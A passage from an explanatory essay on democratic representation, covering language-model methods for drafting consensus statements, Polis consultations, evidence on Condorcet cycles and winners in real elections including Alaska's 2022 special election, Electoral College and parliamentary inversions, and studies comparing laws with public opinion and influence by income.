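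The referendum paradox could return here. If every tier sided with its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could determine the final statement. Statements that give extra weight to minorities would reduce this risk, but experiments with groups of five can't show by how much.

### Several statements for a divided group

Some groups don't have much common ground, so Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, look for a small set of statements that represents the whole range of opinion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

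Their guarantee is that if any 20 people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, say "excellent", at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates that highly. This is weaker than promising all 20 a statement they like, but it rules out giving all 20 people statements they rate lower. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list.

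The method needs a language model to do two things: predict how a person would rate a given statement, and write the statement that a given number of people would like best. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Write the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the people who remain.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who like it most, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until everyone has a statement.

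To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement "excellent", and consider the round in which the first of them is set aside. All 20 are still available at the start of that round, so the model could write that statement. The one it does write must do at least as well, so everyone set aside in that round rates their statement "excellent" or better, including at least one of the 20.

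The proof assumes that the model can take everyone's opinions into account at once. In this example, no method can give the guarantee if the model can handle only 16 people at a time, because each set of 16 might have an unpopular statement that suits it, and the model might never find the popular ones. Real opinions are probably more orderly than that. Fish and colleagues proved that if they are, a random sample of people is enough. The sample's size doesn't depend on the population, but it grows with about the fourth power of the number of statements.

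In August 2024, researchers asked 100 Americans to write about abortion and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. The researchers then matched each person with one statement from each set, assigning 20 people to each statement.

| How well the matched statement captured the person's view | Fish and colleagues' method | Single prompt |
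|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

The difference is small, and both columns show the statements at their best, because Fish and colleagues used people's own ratings to find the best possible match. A stricter check is to look for a group of people who would all have rated the same statement from the other set higher than any of them rated their own. The largest such group had five people for Fish and colleagues' statements and nine for the single prompt's, and it would take 20 to break the guarantee.

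The model's predictions were also imperfect, with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a successor with the same main title, shows that errors weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. The shortfall in ratings is at most twice the largest prediction error, plus the gap between the model's statements and the best ones. The average error can't be used to calculate this limit, since some individual errors are much larger.

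A set of statements describes public opinion, but a legislature would still have to decide what the law should be. Three of the five statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights, one was clearly against, and one was in between.

### Polis and government consultations

Governments have had more experience with Polis, an online platform that maps opinions without needing a language model. Participants submit short statements and vote on those written by others. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. To score a statement when there are two groups, it multiplies the shares of each that agree. Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20:

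| | Support in large group | Support in small group | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Second statement | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

The second statement scores higher although fewer people support it, so Polis's scores do not show what most people want. Chooi and colleagues add that this kind of score protects only the groups that the software identifies, so it may not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups.

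In the best-known case, people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate ride-hailing apps, as part of a public process called vTaiwan. Dong and colleagues note that it contributed to later legislation. Austria also used Polis alongside its national citizens' assembly on climate policy. In the Taiwanese consultation and three of the Austrian ones, Dong and colleagues again found no sign that vaguer statements won broader support.

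Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which summarises 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, reports that more than 18,000 people took part in a 2024 Polis consultation called "What do you think, Finland?". In the same year, an AI tool in Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time it took to analyse responses to a public consultation. These figures measure participation and staff time, and a government can do well on both without adopting anything people asked for.

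A large turnout also doesn't make a consultation representative. Finland has about 5.6 million people. By Meng's formula, if the correlation between taking part and holding a certain opinion were just 0.005, polling the 18,000 participants would estimate support for that opinion no more accurately than polling a random sample of about 130 people. This matters more if the government is counting supporters than if it is looking for ideas.

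Summarising the responses can also lose information. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), the American legal scholar Beth Simone Noveck argues that every automated summary determines what officials will notice and what will disappear. She proposes that summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace each claim to its source. She also proposes that the people represented should be able to challenge the summaries, and that the summaries should be clearly linked to a decision.

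The flood wall example shows why tracing claims back to the original comments matters. Suppose the three residents who want to spend nothing have different reasons. One can't afford the tax, one doubts the flood forecasts, and one doesn't want to lose the riverside path. "Most residents oppose the wall" would be an accurate summary, but an official who could look up the comments would find that a wall with a path along the top might win three votes to two.

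## What ballots from real elections show

Proofs establish what can go wrong in a vote, but only records of real elections can show how often it does. Three problems need separate counts, because one can be fairly common while another hardly ever happens. An election may have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle, it may have a Condorcet winner who loses, or a candidate or party may take office although a rival got more votes.

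### The search for cycles

Riker treated majority cycles as a reason to doubt that the people have a will at all, but researchers long had little good data on how often cycles occur. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the evidence and called the question "still unsettled".

The largest study since then is *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025). It uses surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties and unrated options below rated ones. For every pair of options, they then counted how many people preferred each one.

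All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, and so did all 41 presidential elections except Peru's in 2011. Cycles can also occur among the losing options. Of the 8,099 sets of three options from the same election, five were cyclic, or 0.06 per cent. If voters were equally likely to hold every possible ranking, about 9 per cent would be cyclic, or roughly 700 sets.

A survey can miss a cycle that exists in the electorate, or show one that doesn't exist. Barbaro and Kurella used a *bootstrap* test to see how much the results depended on who happened to answer. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples from the original respondents, each the same size as the original sample, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle.

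In a discussion paper from January 2025 with the same title, they reported no cycles "with only one exception", which was Peru. The abstract of the published article reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any election. The article's unweighted sample for Peru still has the cycle, but 73.9 per cent of the bootstrap samples don't. With survey weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of the 10,000 samples has a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo, who finished fourth in the real election, is the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of them.

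The weights give a better reason to doubt the cycles than the bootstrap does. A cycle that appears in a quarter of the bootstrap samples could easily be real, but the discussion paper rejected any cycle that was missing from more than 5 per cent of them, which made cycles easy to dismiss. However, the weights are available for only some of the elections, and they don't always remove cycles. In Croatia's 2007 election, applying them produced cycles in 11.4 per cent of the samples.

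Even very close contests seldom come near to a cycle. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. A cycle could arise if GroenLinks overtook the VVD and the VVD overtook D66. Any complete ranking that helps with one of these changes hinders the other, except GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last. That ranking puts the left and the right ahead of the centre, and only about 5 per cent of respondents had it.

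Earlier research had found two likely cycles in national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Barbaro and Kurella's results don't contradict these findings, because their data start in 1996 and leave out American elections in which the survey covered only two candidates. They also mention a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis. In most of them, no party strictly beat all the others, but cycles weren't the reason, because every election had at least one party that no other party beat.

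This evidence is strong for parties and candidates, but much weaker for the countless possible policies that McKelvey's theorem covers. In 83 per cent of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to account for people's ratings. If people's views on policy also have two or three dimensions, there is probably no Condorcet winner among all possible policies, even in a country where one party beats every other.

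### Cycles in ranked ballots

Some places ask voters to rank the candidates, so researchers can check the ballots directly for cycles. Todd and Volić (2026) did this in *BallotRank* for nearly 2,000 elections and a large collection of online polls.

| Source of ballots | Number of elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
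| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

Cycles and ties aren't rare in the online polls. These polls tend to have few voters and many options, and the options needn't fall along a left-to-right line, as political parties roughly do.

Both American exceptions were very close. In a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah head to head by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah took the seat. If eight of the roughly 10,000 voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, a similar change by 24 voters could have ended the cycle. The voters in both races were almost evenly split, so neither cycle is good evidence that they had no coherent view.

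### The Alaska special election of 2022

A Condorcet winner can still lose. The best-documented case is the August 2022 election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. Alaska used *instant-runoff voting*, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. If no candidate has more than half of the first choices, the last-place candidate drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next choice marked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots that still list a remaining candidate.

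The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the rankings from the state's ballot records:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
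| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola, and 11,290 ranked neither and were not counted in the final round. Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

The same ballots show how Begich would have done against each rival alone. His own 53,810 voters preferred him to Peltola, as did the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second, so he would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. He would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, even though he was eliminated first.

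Begich's lead of 8,408 over Peltola does not count the 21,272 people who voted only for Palin and so expressed no preference between the two. They could have reversed the result, but only if about 70 per cent of them preferred Peltola. Among Palin voters who did give a second choice, 90 per cent chose Begich.

Graham-Squire and McCune found other oddities in these ballots. Begich would have won if Palin had not run. If 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. By voting, these people helped elect the candidate they liked least. Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would again have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

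Whether Peltola's victory was a mistake depends on the standard. She had the most first choices, and the rankings can't show which candidate had the lowest social cost. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) estimates that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like. It also estimates that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, where people score the candidates and the two with the highest scores go to an automatic runoff.

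### How often a Condorcet winner loses

Results like Alaska's are rare under instant-runoff voting. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) examined 419 American elections with a Condorcet winner and found that instant-runoff voting failed to elect that candidate in 1.1 per cent of them. In many of these elections failure was impossible, because one candidate had more than half of the first choices, and such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner and always wins. In the 191 or so elections where failure was possible, the rate was a little over 2 per cent.

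The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy reached a similar conclusion from about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, half of them political. Instant-runoff voting and rules that always elect the Condorcet winner nearly always chose the same winner. Ties aside, instant-runoff voting also can't elect a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate who loses to every other candidate one-on-one. McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that such a candidate would lose the final round to the other remaining candidate.

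A more common weakness is that ballots run out of choices. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. They found that the eventual winner often had less than half of all votes cast, as Peltola did with 48.4 per cent.

Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella used their surveys to see what happened to Condorcet winners after an election. The number of elections of each type is in brackets.

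| | Parliament, plurality (26) | Parliament, proportional (135) | Parliament, mixed (51) | President (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner came first | 68% | 61% | 82% | 79% |
| Condorcet winner led the government | 88% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Condorcet winner was in the government | 92% | 89% | 98% | – |
| Condorcet loser was in the government | 0% | 13% | 6% | 2% |

By this measure, presidential elections went to someone other than the Condorcet winner about a fifth of the time, far more often than American instant-runoff elections did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the presidential figure comes from surveys and the instant-runoff figure from ballots. Unlike instant-runoff voting, plurality voting can also elect the Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one-on-one. In the Mexican survey from 2000, Vicente Fox was the Condorcet loser,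 yet he won the presidency, while the Condorcet winner came third.

The low figures for proportional systems need careful interpretation. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010, 2017 and 2021 with 7, 12 and 15 per cent of the vote. Many people found it an acceptable compromise, but it was the favourite of few. Someone who thinks a parliament should reflect the range of public opinion wouldn't necessarily want such a party to lead the government. A place in a coalition may be a fair result, and Condorcet winners got one 89 per cent of the time under proportional rules.

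### Presidents with fewer votes

An *inversion* occurs when the candidate with the most votes loses. Americans choose their president through the Electoral College, in which nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins there, so a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes nationally than an opponent. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, count four inversions between 1836 and 2016, in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. Some scholars add 1960, because many of the Alabama votes usually credited to John F. Kennedy were for Democratic electors who opposed him.

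Four cases are too few to show whether inversions are flukes, so Geruso and colleagues simulated elections. They divided American history into periods in which the same two parties competed and had roughly stable support across the states. For each period, they estimated every state's expected result and how much results tend to swing, nationally and state by state. They then generated many thousands of elections and compared the winner of the national vote with the winner of the Electoral College in each.

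In elections decided by less than one percentage point of the popular vote, the estimated chance of an inversion, where the candidate with fewer votes wins, was 42 per cent for recent decades, 44 per cent for 1872–1888 and 39 per cent for 1836–1852. A coin toss would pick that candidate half the time, so the Electoral College does only slightly better in races this close. The estimate for recent decades barely changed across 109 versions of the model and never fell below 40 per cent. Six actual elections from 1836 to 2016 were this close, and two of them were inversions, or three if 1960 is counted as one.

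An inversion in a nearly tied election leaves the result close to what voters wanted, but inversions can also happen at wider margins. Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 despite winning the national vote by 2.1 points. Geruso and colleagues estimate that a modern Democrat who leads by three points, or about four million votes, has a 15 per cent chance of losing. In recent decades the system has favoured Republicans, who would be expected to win the presidency about 65 per cent of the time when they narrowly lose the national vote. In the 1870s and 1880s, it favoured Democrats.

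The national vote is also an imperfect benchmark. Candidates campaign mainly in the few states that could go either way, and people elsewhere know that their votes are unlikely to matter. If the national vote decided the election, campaigns and turnout would be different. In 2000, when the gap was half a percentage point, the candidate who led the national vote might have lost under that rule.

### Parliaments with the votes reversed

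In parliaments elected by district, too, the party with the most votes has sometimes won fewer seats than a rival. This happened in Britain in 1929 and 1951, for which the LSE gives the votes, and in February 1974, which the Electoral Reform Society's *More votes but fewer seats?* covers. It also happened in Canada in 1979, as Geruso and colleagues describe, and in 2019 and 2021, for which the Electoral Reform Society's *First Past the Post has played havoc with Canadian federal elections* gives the seats.

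| Election | Party with more votes | Lead in votes (points) | Its seats | Party with more seats | Its seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1929 | Conservatives | 1.1 | 260 | Labour | 288 |
| UK, 1951 | Labour | 0.8 | 295 | Conservatives | 321 |
| UK, February 1974 | Conservatives | 0.7 | 297 | Labour | 301 |
| Canada, 1979 | Liberals | 4 | 114 | Progressive Conservatives | 136 |
| Canada, 2019 | Conservatives | 1.2 | 121 | Liberals | 157 |
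| Canada, 2021 | Conservatives | about 1 | 119 | Liberals | 160 |

The Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, calls these "wrong winner" elections. It also counts New Zealand's 1978 and 1981 elections, which helped lead that country to adopt a new voting system.

A party that wins the most seats with fewer votes than a rival is not always the "wrong winner". In Canada's 2019 election, the Conservatives had 34.3 per cent of the vote and the Liberals had 33.1 per cent, according to Econlib's *Thoughts on Canada’s Election* (2021), but the Liberals won the most seats. Nearly a third of voters chose some other party, and the totals don't show which of the two leading parties they preferred. By Barbaro and Kurella's count, based on survey data, the Liberals were the Condorcet winner, meaning they would have beaten each rival one-to-one. In Britain's 2017 election, the Conservatives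 came first in both votes and seats, but the Condorcet winner in the survey was Labour.

### What the ballots leave out

All these comparisons treat votes as a record of what people want, but the people who didn't vote may have wanted something else. In 1888, the Democrat Grover Cleveland won the national vote by less than one point but lost the presidency to the Republican Benjamin Harrison. Southern states received electors for all their residents, including the Black residents they kept from voting. Black southerners mostly supported the Republicans, so Harrison might well have won the national vote too if they had been free to vote. Keeping them from voting was a larger failure than the Electoral College's inversion of the national vote, which is the only failure visible in the vote count.

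Votes may also be insincere. If Labour supporters vote Liberal Democrat to keep the Conservatives out, the national totals understate support for Labour. Voters can still gain by voting insincerely on ranked ballots. In Alaska, fewer than 2,600 of the people who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich by putting him first instead, and their ballots would have looked like those of his sincere supporters. People probably answered more honestly in the survey ratings that Barbaro and Kurella used, since rating a party in a survey can't help it win, but about 8 per cent of respondents gave no ratings and were left out of the analysis.

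Finally, a Condorcet winner is only known to beat the other options on the ballot. Alaska's special election would have had a fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, but he withdrew before the vote. The ballots can't show whether he would have beaten Begich. They also can't show which policies people wanted, because each candidate stood for many policies at once.

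## Comparisons of laws with opinion surveys

Researchers can survey people about a particular policy and compare the answers with what the government does. The usual standard is *congruence*, which means that a law or policy matches what a majority says it wants. A good survey also reaches people who don't vote, so its majority is a reasonable estimate of the full-participation benchmark under majority rule.

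Many researchers measure *responsiveness* instead, which is how closely policy moves with opinion, either over time or from place to place. The two are easy to confuse. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, separates them with an example about the minimum wage:

| | Residents want at first | Residents want later | Law at first | Law later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
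| State A | $10 | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| State B | $8 | $9 | $11 | $12 |

State B is perfectly responsive because its minimum wage rises by a dollar when its residents want a dollar more, but the wage is $3 higher than they want both before and after the change. State A's minimum wage stays the same when opinion changes, and it ends up being exactly the wage its residents want.

Matsusaka tested whether responsiveness and congruence go together, using 33 laws that opponents had forced to a referendum in ten American states. The results let him compare each legislator's vote with the majority in their district. Legislators sided with their district 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Responsiveness was almost useless for predicting congruence. It was highest in the North Dakota senate's 2015 vote on allowing corporations to run dairy and pig farms,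 yet only 36 per cent of those senators voted with their districts. Senators were more likely to back the law where it had more support, but many backed it in districts where most voters opposed it.

Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2014) found that members of the US House of Representatives had become considerably more responsive to their constituents over 40 years, while the House as a whole had become less representative. It moved too far left under Democratic majorities and too far right under Republican ones.

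### 103 issues before Congress

*Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) measured how often Congress did what most Americans wanted on 103 issues between 2006 and 2022. It used a national survey with about 20,000 respondents in odd-numbered years and 60,000 in even-numbered ones. Each summer, the survey's directors picked five to seven of the most important bills before Congress, judging importance by newspaper coverage and published lists of key votes. In the autumn, they asked respondents whether they supported each bill, describing what it would do without mentioning a party. Because many of these bills had not yet come to a vote, the sample includes some that congressional leaders later kept from a vote.

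Congress agreed with the public if it passed a bill that a majority supported, or failed to pass one that a majority opposed. The table shows each outcome as a rounded share of all 103 issues.

| | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in favour | 38% | 33% |
| Majority against | 11% | 17% |

The two kinds of agreement add up to 55 per cent. About three-quarters of the failures were popular bills that didn't pass.

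Most of these bills died in the Senate. Of the 103 issues, 95 needed the approval of both chambers:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Popular bills passed | 60 of 69 | 37 of 69 |
| Unpopular bills rejected | 13 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Agreement with the majority | 77% | 57% |

The House passed 22 bills that never reached a vote in the Senate, and 19 of them had majority support.

One reason is the filibuster. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a united minority party can usually block them. More than half of the popular bills that divided the two parties' voters did pass, but Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found special circumstances behind each. Some passed under George W. Bush, who was willing to compromise. Others passed in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats briefly held 60 seats or could find a few Republican votes. The rest used budget reconciliation, a procedure that bypasses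 the filibuster for some tax and spending bills. The same obstacles also stopped nine of the ten unpopular bills that divided the parties, including two attempts to repeal President Obama's health-care law.

Bills that appealed to both parties' voters had the outcome the majority wanted about two-thirds of the time when one party controlled both chambers, but only about 40 per cent of the time when control was split. In 2019, for example, the House passed a bill to require background checks for gun buyers. More than 90 per cent of Democratic voters and 80 per cent of Republican voters supported it, but the Senate did not pass it.

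Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found little sign that giving every state two senators, whatever its population, makes the Senate depart from national opinion. A bill that is popular nationally is nearly always popular in most states. When the Senate voted in 2018 on appointing Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, 53 per cent of Americans opposed him, as did majorities in about 60 per cent of the states. He was confirmed because senators, including 16 Republicans, voted against the majority in their own states.

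### What 55 per cent should be compared with

The public supported 71 per cent of the bills, and Congress passed 49 per cent. If popularity had made no difference to which bills passed, the expected rate of agreement would have been

0.71 × 0.49 + 0.29 × 0.51 = 0.50

Congress did only about five percentage points better than it would have by choosing bills at random. With 103 issues, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

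A Congress that passed every bill would have agreed with the public 71 per cent of the time. The House's 77 per cent is less impressive because it would have agreed with the public 73 per cent of the time by passing all 95 bills. Its agreement was high mainly because it passed most bills, and most were popular. Congress as a whole passed only 49 per cent of bills, which would have limited its agreement to 78 per cent even if every bill it passed had been popular.

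Perfect agreement between laws and public opinion may be the wrong goal if the public is sometimes badly informed or changes its mind. But anyone who thinks Congress is right to overrule the majority on some issues should want it to do so for good reasons, and a result this close to chance is not evidence that it does.

### American states and European countries

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, education and law enforcement. State policy was highly responsive to opinion, but it matched the majority's view only about half the time.

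These findings are compatible. Suppose support for a law ranges from 51 to 70 per cent across 20 states, with each state one point above the last, and states adopt the law only when support is above 60 per cent. Opinion then perfectly predicts which states have the law, yet half the states lack a law that most of their residents want.

*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of the states, confirms the shortfall with newer data, though it finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. In *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka examined ten issues in all 50 states and found that law and opinion agreed 59 per cent of the time. Agreement was 17 to 19 per cent higher in states where citizens can put their own proposals to a vote. Those states may differ from the others in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if legislators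 sometimes block policies that people want.

European governments seem to do somewhat better. *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2018) compared public opinion on 20 issues, such as banning smoking in bars, with the law in 31 countries. The two agreed in 63 per cent of cases. Agreement varied more between issues than between countries. Every country studied had the policy its public wanted on military involvement in Afghanistan, but only 7 per cent did on warning labels for alcohol.

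The 63 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 55 per cent for Congress. Rasmussen and colleagues looked at laws already in force, so a popular law from decades ago counts as agreement. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki looked at bills under debate, most of which would have changed the law.

Rasmussen and colleagues also tested whether political institutions mattered. Electoral systems, federalism and the balance between governments and parliaments made no clear difference. The likelihood of agreement was 57 per cent in countries with two legislative chambers and 69 per cent in countries with one. This fits the American evidence about the Senate, although the number of chambers was the only one of several institutional features to show an effect.

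### Whose preferences count

An overall rate of agreement between laws and public opinion can hide whose preferences prevail. In 2014, the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among the affluent (people at the 90th percentile). They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether the policy changed within four years.

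Gilens and Page found that support from middle-income people, considered alone, predicted whether a policy changed, with a coefficient of 0.64. That coefficient fell to 0.03 when they controlled for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, which means that among proposals those two groups liked equally, extra support from the middle made almost no difference. The coefficient for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

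Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, points out that the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the data and found that the groups agreed on more than 90 per cent of proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. Out of 1,779 proposals, the rich therefore won at most about 11 more times than the middle class.

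The political scientist Peter Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income Americans don't revolt because their preferences overlap with those of richer Americans, so they usually get policies they like. Gilens objected to this explanation in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. As in the disagreement about minimum wages, policy can match what middle-income people want without responding to them. People who get their way only because richer people agree with them have no protection if the richer people change their minds.

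Some research on unequal influence, including earlier work by Gilens, used only proposals on which income groups differed. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this creates *Simpson's paradox*, where a pattern that exists in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Here the parts are the proposals that affluent people like more than poorer people do and the proposals that they like less.

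Leaving out the proposals on which rich and poor agree can mislead, as a reader's comment on Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, shows. Suppose politicians give the two groups equal weight. If 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich support one proposal, and the figures are reversed for another, both proposals have the same chance of passing. Anyone who looked only at these two would think that neither group had any influence.

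But finding a positive relationship within each part doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor. It would also appear if they listened only to the affluent:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The first two proposals have more support among the affluent than among the poor, and the last two have less. The chance of passing always equals support among the affluent, so the poor have no influence. Yet within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. This relationship disappears when all four proposals are analyzed together, which in this case correctly reflects the poor's lack of influence.

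Gilens and Page's 2014 study used all 1,779 proposals, so the objection about leaving out cases doesn't apply directly to it. Enns accepts that proposals were more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than other people did, but he doubts that this amounts to an advantage. He and Gelman agree that data on people at the 90th percentile of income can't show how much influence the truly rich have.

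Evidence from Europe points to a small gap between rich and poor in how often policy matches their opinions. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) combined surveys of about two million people in 30 countries with records of what happened to about 3,000 policy proposals. For each proposal, it calculated the share of each income group that got the result they wanted, counting supporters if the policy changed within five years and opponents if it didn't. On average, this share was 53.7 per cent for the poorest fifth, 55.1 per cent for the middle and 57.1 per cent for the richest fifth.

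Part of the gap may come from inertia. Poorer people supported change slightly more, averaging 51.3 per cent compared with 48.0 per cent among the richest fifth. If only a third of proposals succeeded and politicians ignored income, this difference alone would produce about a third of the gap.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Persson and Sundell found that the majority of the poorest fifth got its way 40 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the middle and 48 per cent for the richest fifth. They trust this measure less, because small changes in question wording can turn a minority into a majority. The poor do worst by both measures. Persson and Sundell could not explain the gap by a country's economic inequality, campaign-finance rules, turnout or union membership.

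### Misjudged majorities

A group sometimes does something its members don't want because each of them misjudges what the others want. This is called the *Abilene paradox*, after a case the American management scholar Jerry Harvey described in 1974. On a very hot afternoon in Texas, he and three relatives drove 53 miles to Abilene for a bad meal. Afterwards they discovered that all four would rather have stayed at home, and that each had gone along to please the others. All four took part and the decision error was zero, so the problem wasn't that people were left out.

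A more general term is *pluralistic ignorance*, which means that most members of a group privately hold one view but think most others don't. This is common on some political questions. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber published a survey of about 6,000 Americans in 2022. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent of Americans did.

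An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that such mistakes can change what people do. In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported on 500 young married men in Riyadh, most of whom privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most also underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Of these men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. A few months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives.

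Politicians also misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate opinion in their own districts on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is partly because Republican citizens were more likely to contact their legislators. Matsusaka's referendum data fit this explanation loosely. Democrats voted with their districts 11 percentage points more often than Republicans did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Legislators from safe seats, where the majority's view is presumably easier to guess, voted with their districts about seven points more often than those from competitive seats.

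If politicians depart from public opinion mainly because they don't know it, giving them survey results should help. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent a random half of New Mexico's state legislators survey results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the other half to vote as their constituents wanted on a spending bill. But in a much larger study, published in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators access to estimates of opinion in their districts, and only 11 per cent looked. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

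Legislators' misjudgement of public opinion probably doesn't explain most of the failures to follow it in Congress, where party leaders can read national polls on gun control or drug prices. Misjudgement is a more plausible explanation in state legislatures, where few pollsters survey individual districts.

### What a survey answer is worth

All these comparisons rely on survey answers to show what people want, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In the US General Social Survey in the mid-1980s, about a quarter of people said the government spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two-thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

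Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki reduced this problem by describing actual bills, but the choice of what to describe still matters. Support for individual parts of the 2017 tax bill ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Only 12 per cent of respondents supported every part, but 56 per cent preferred the whole package to existing law.

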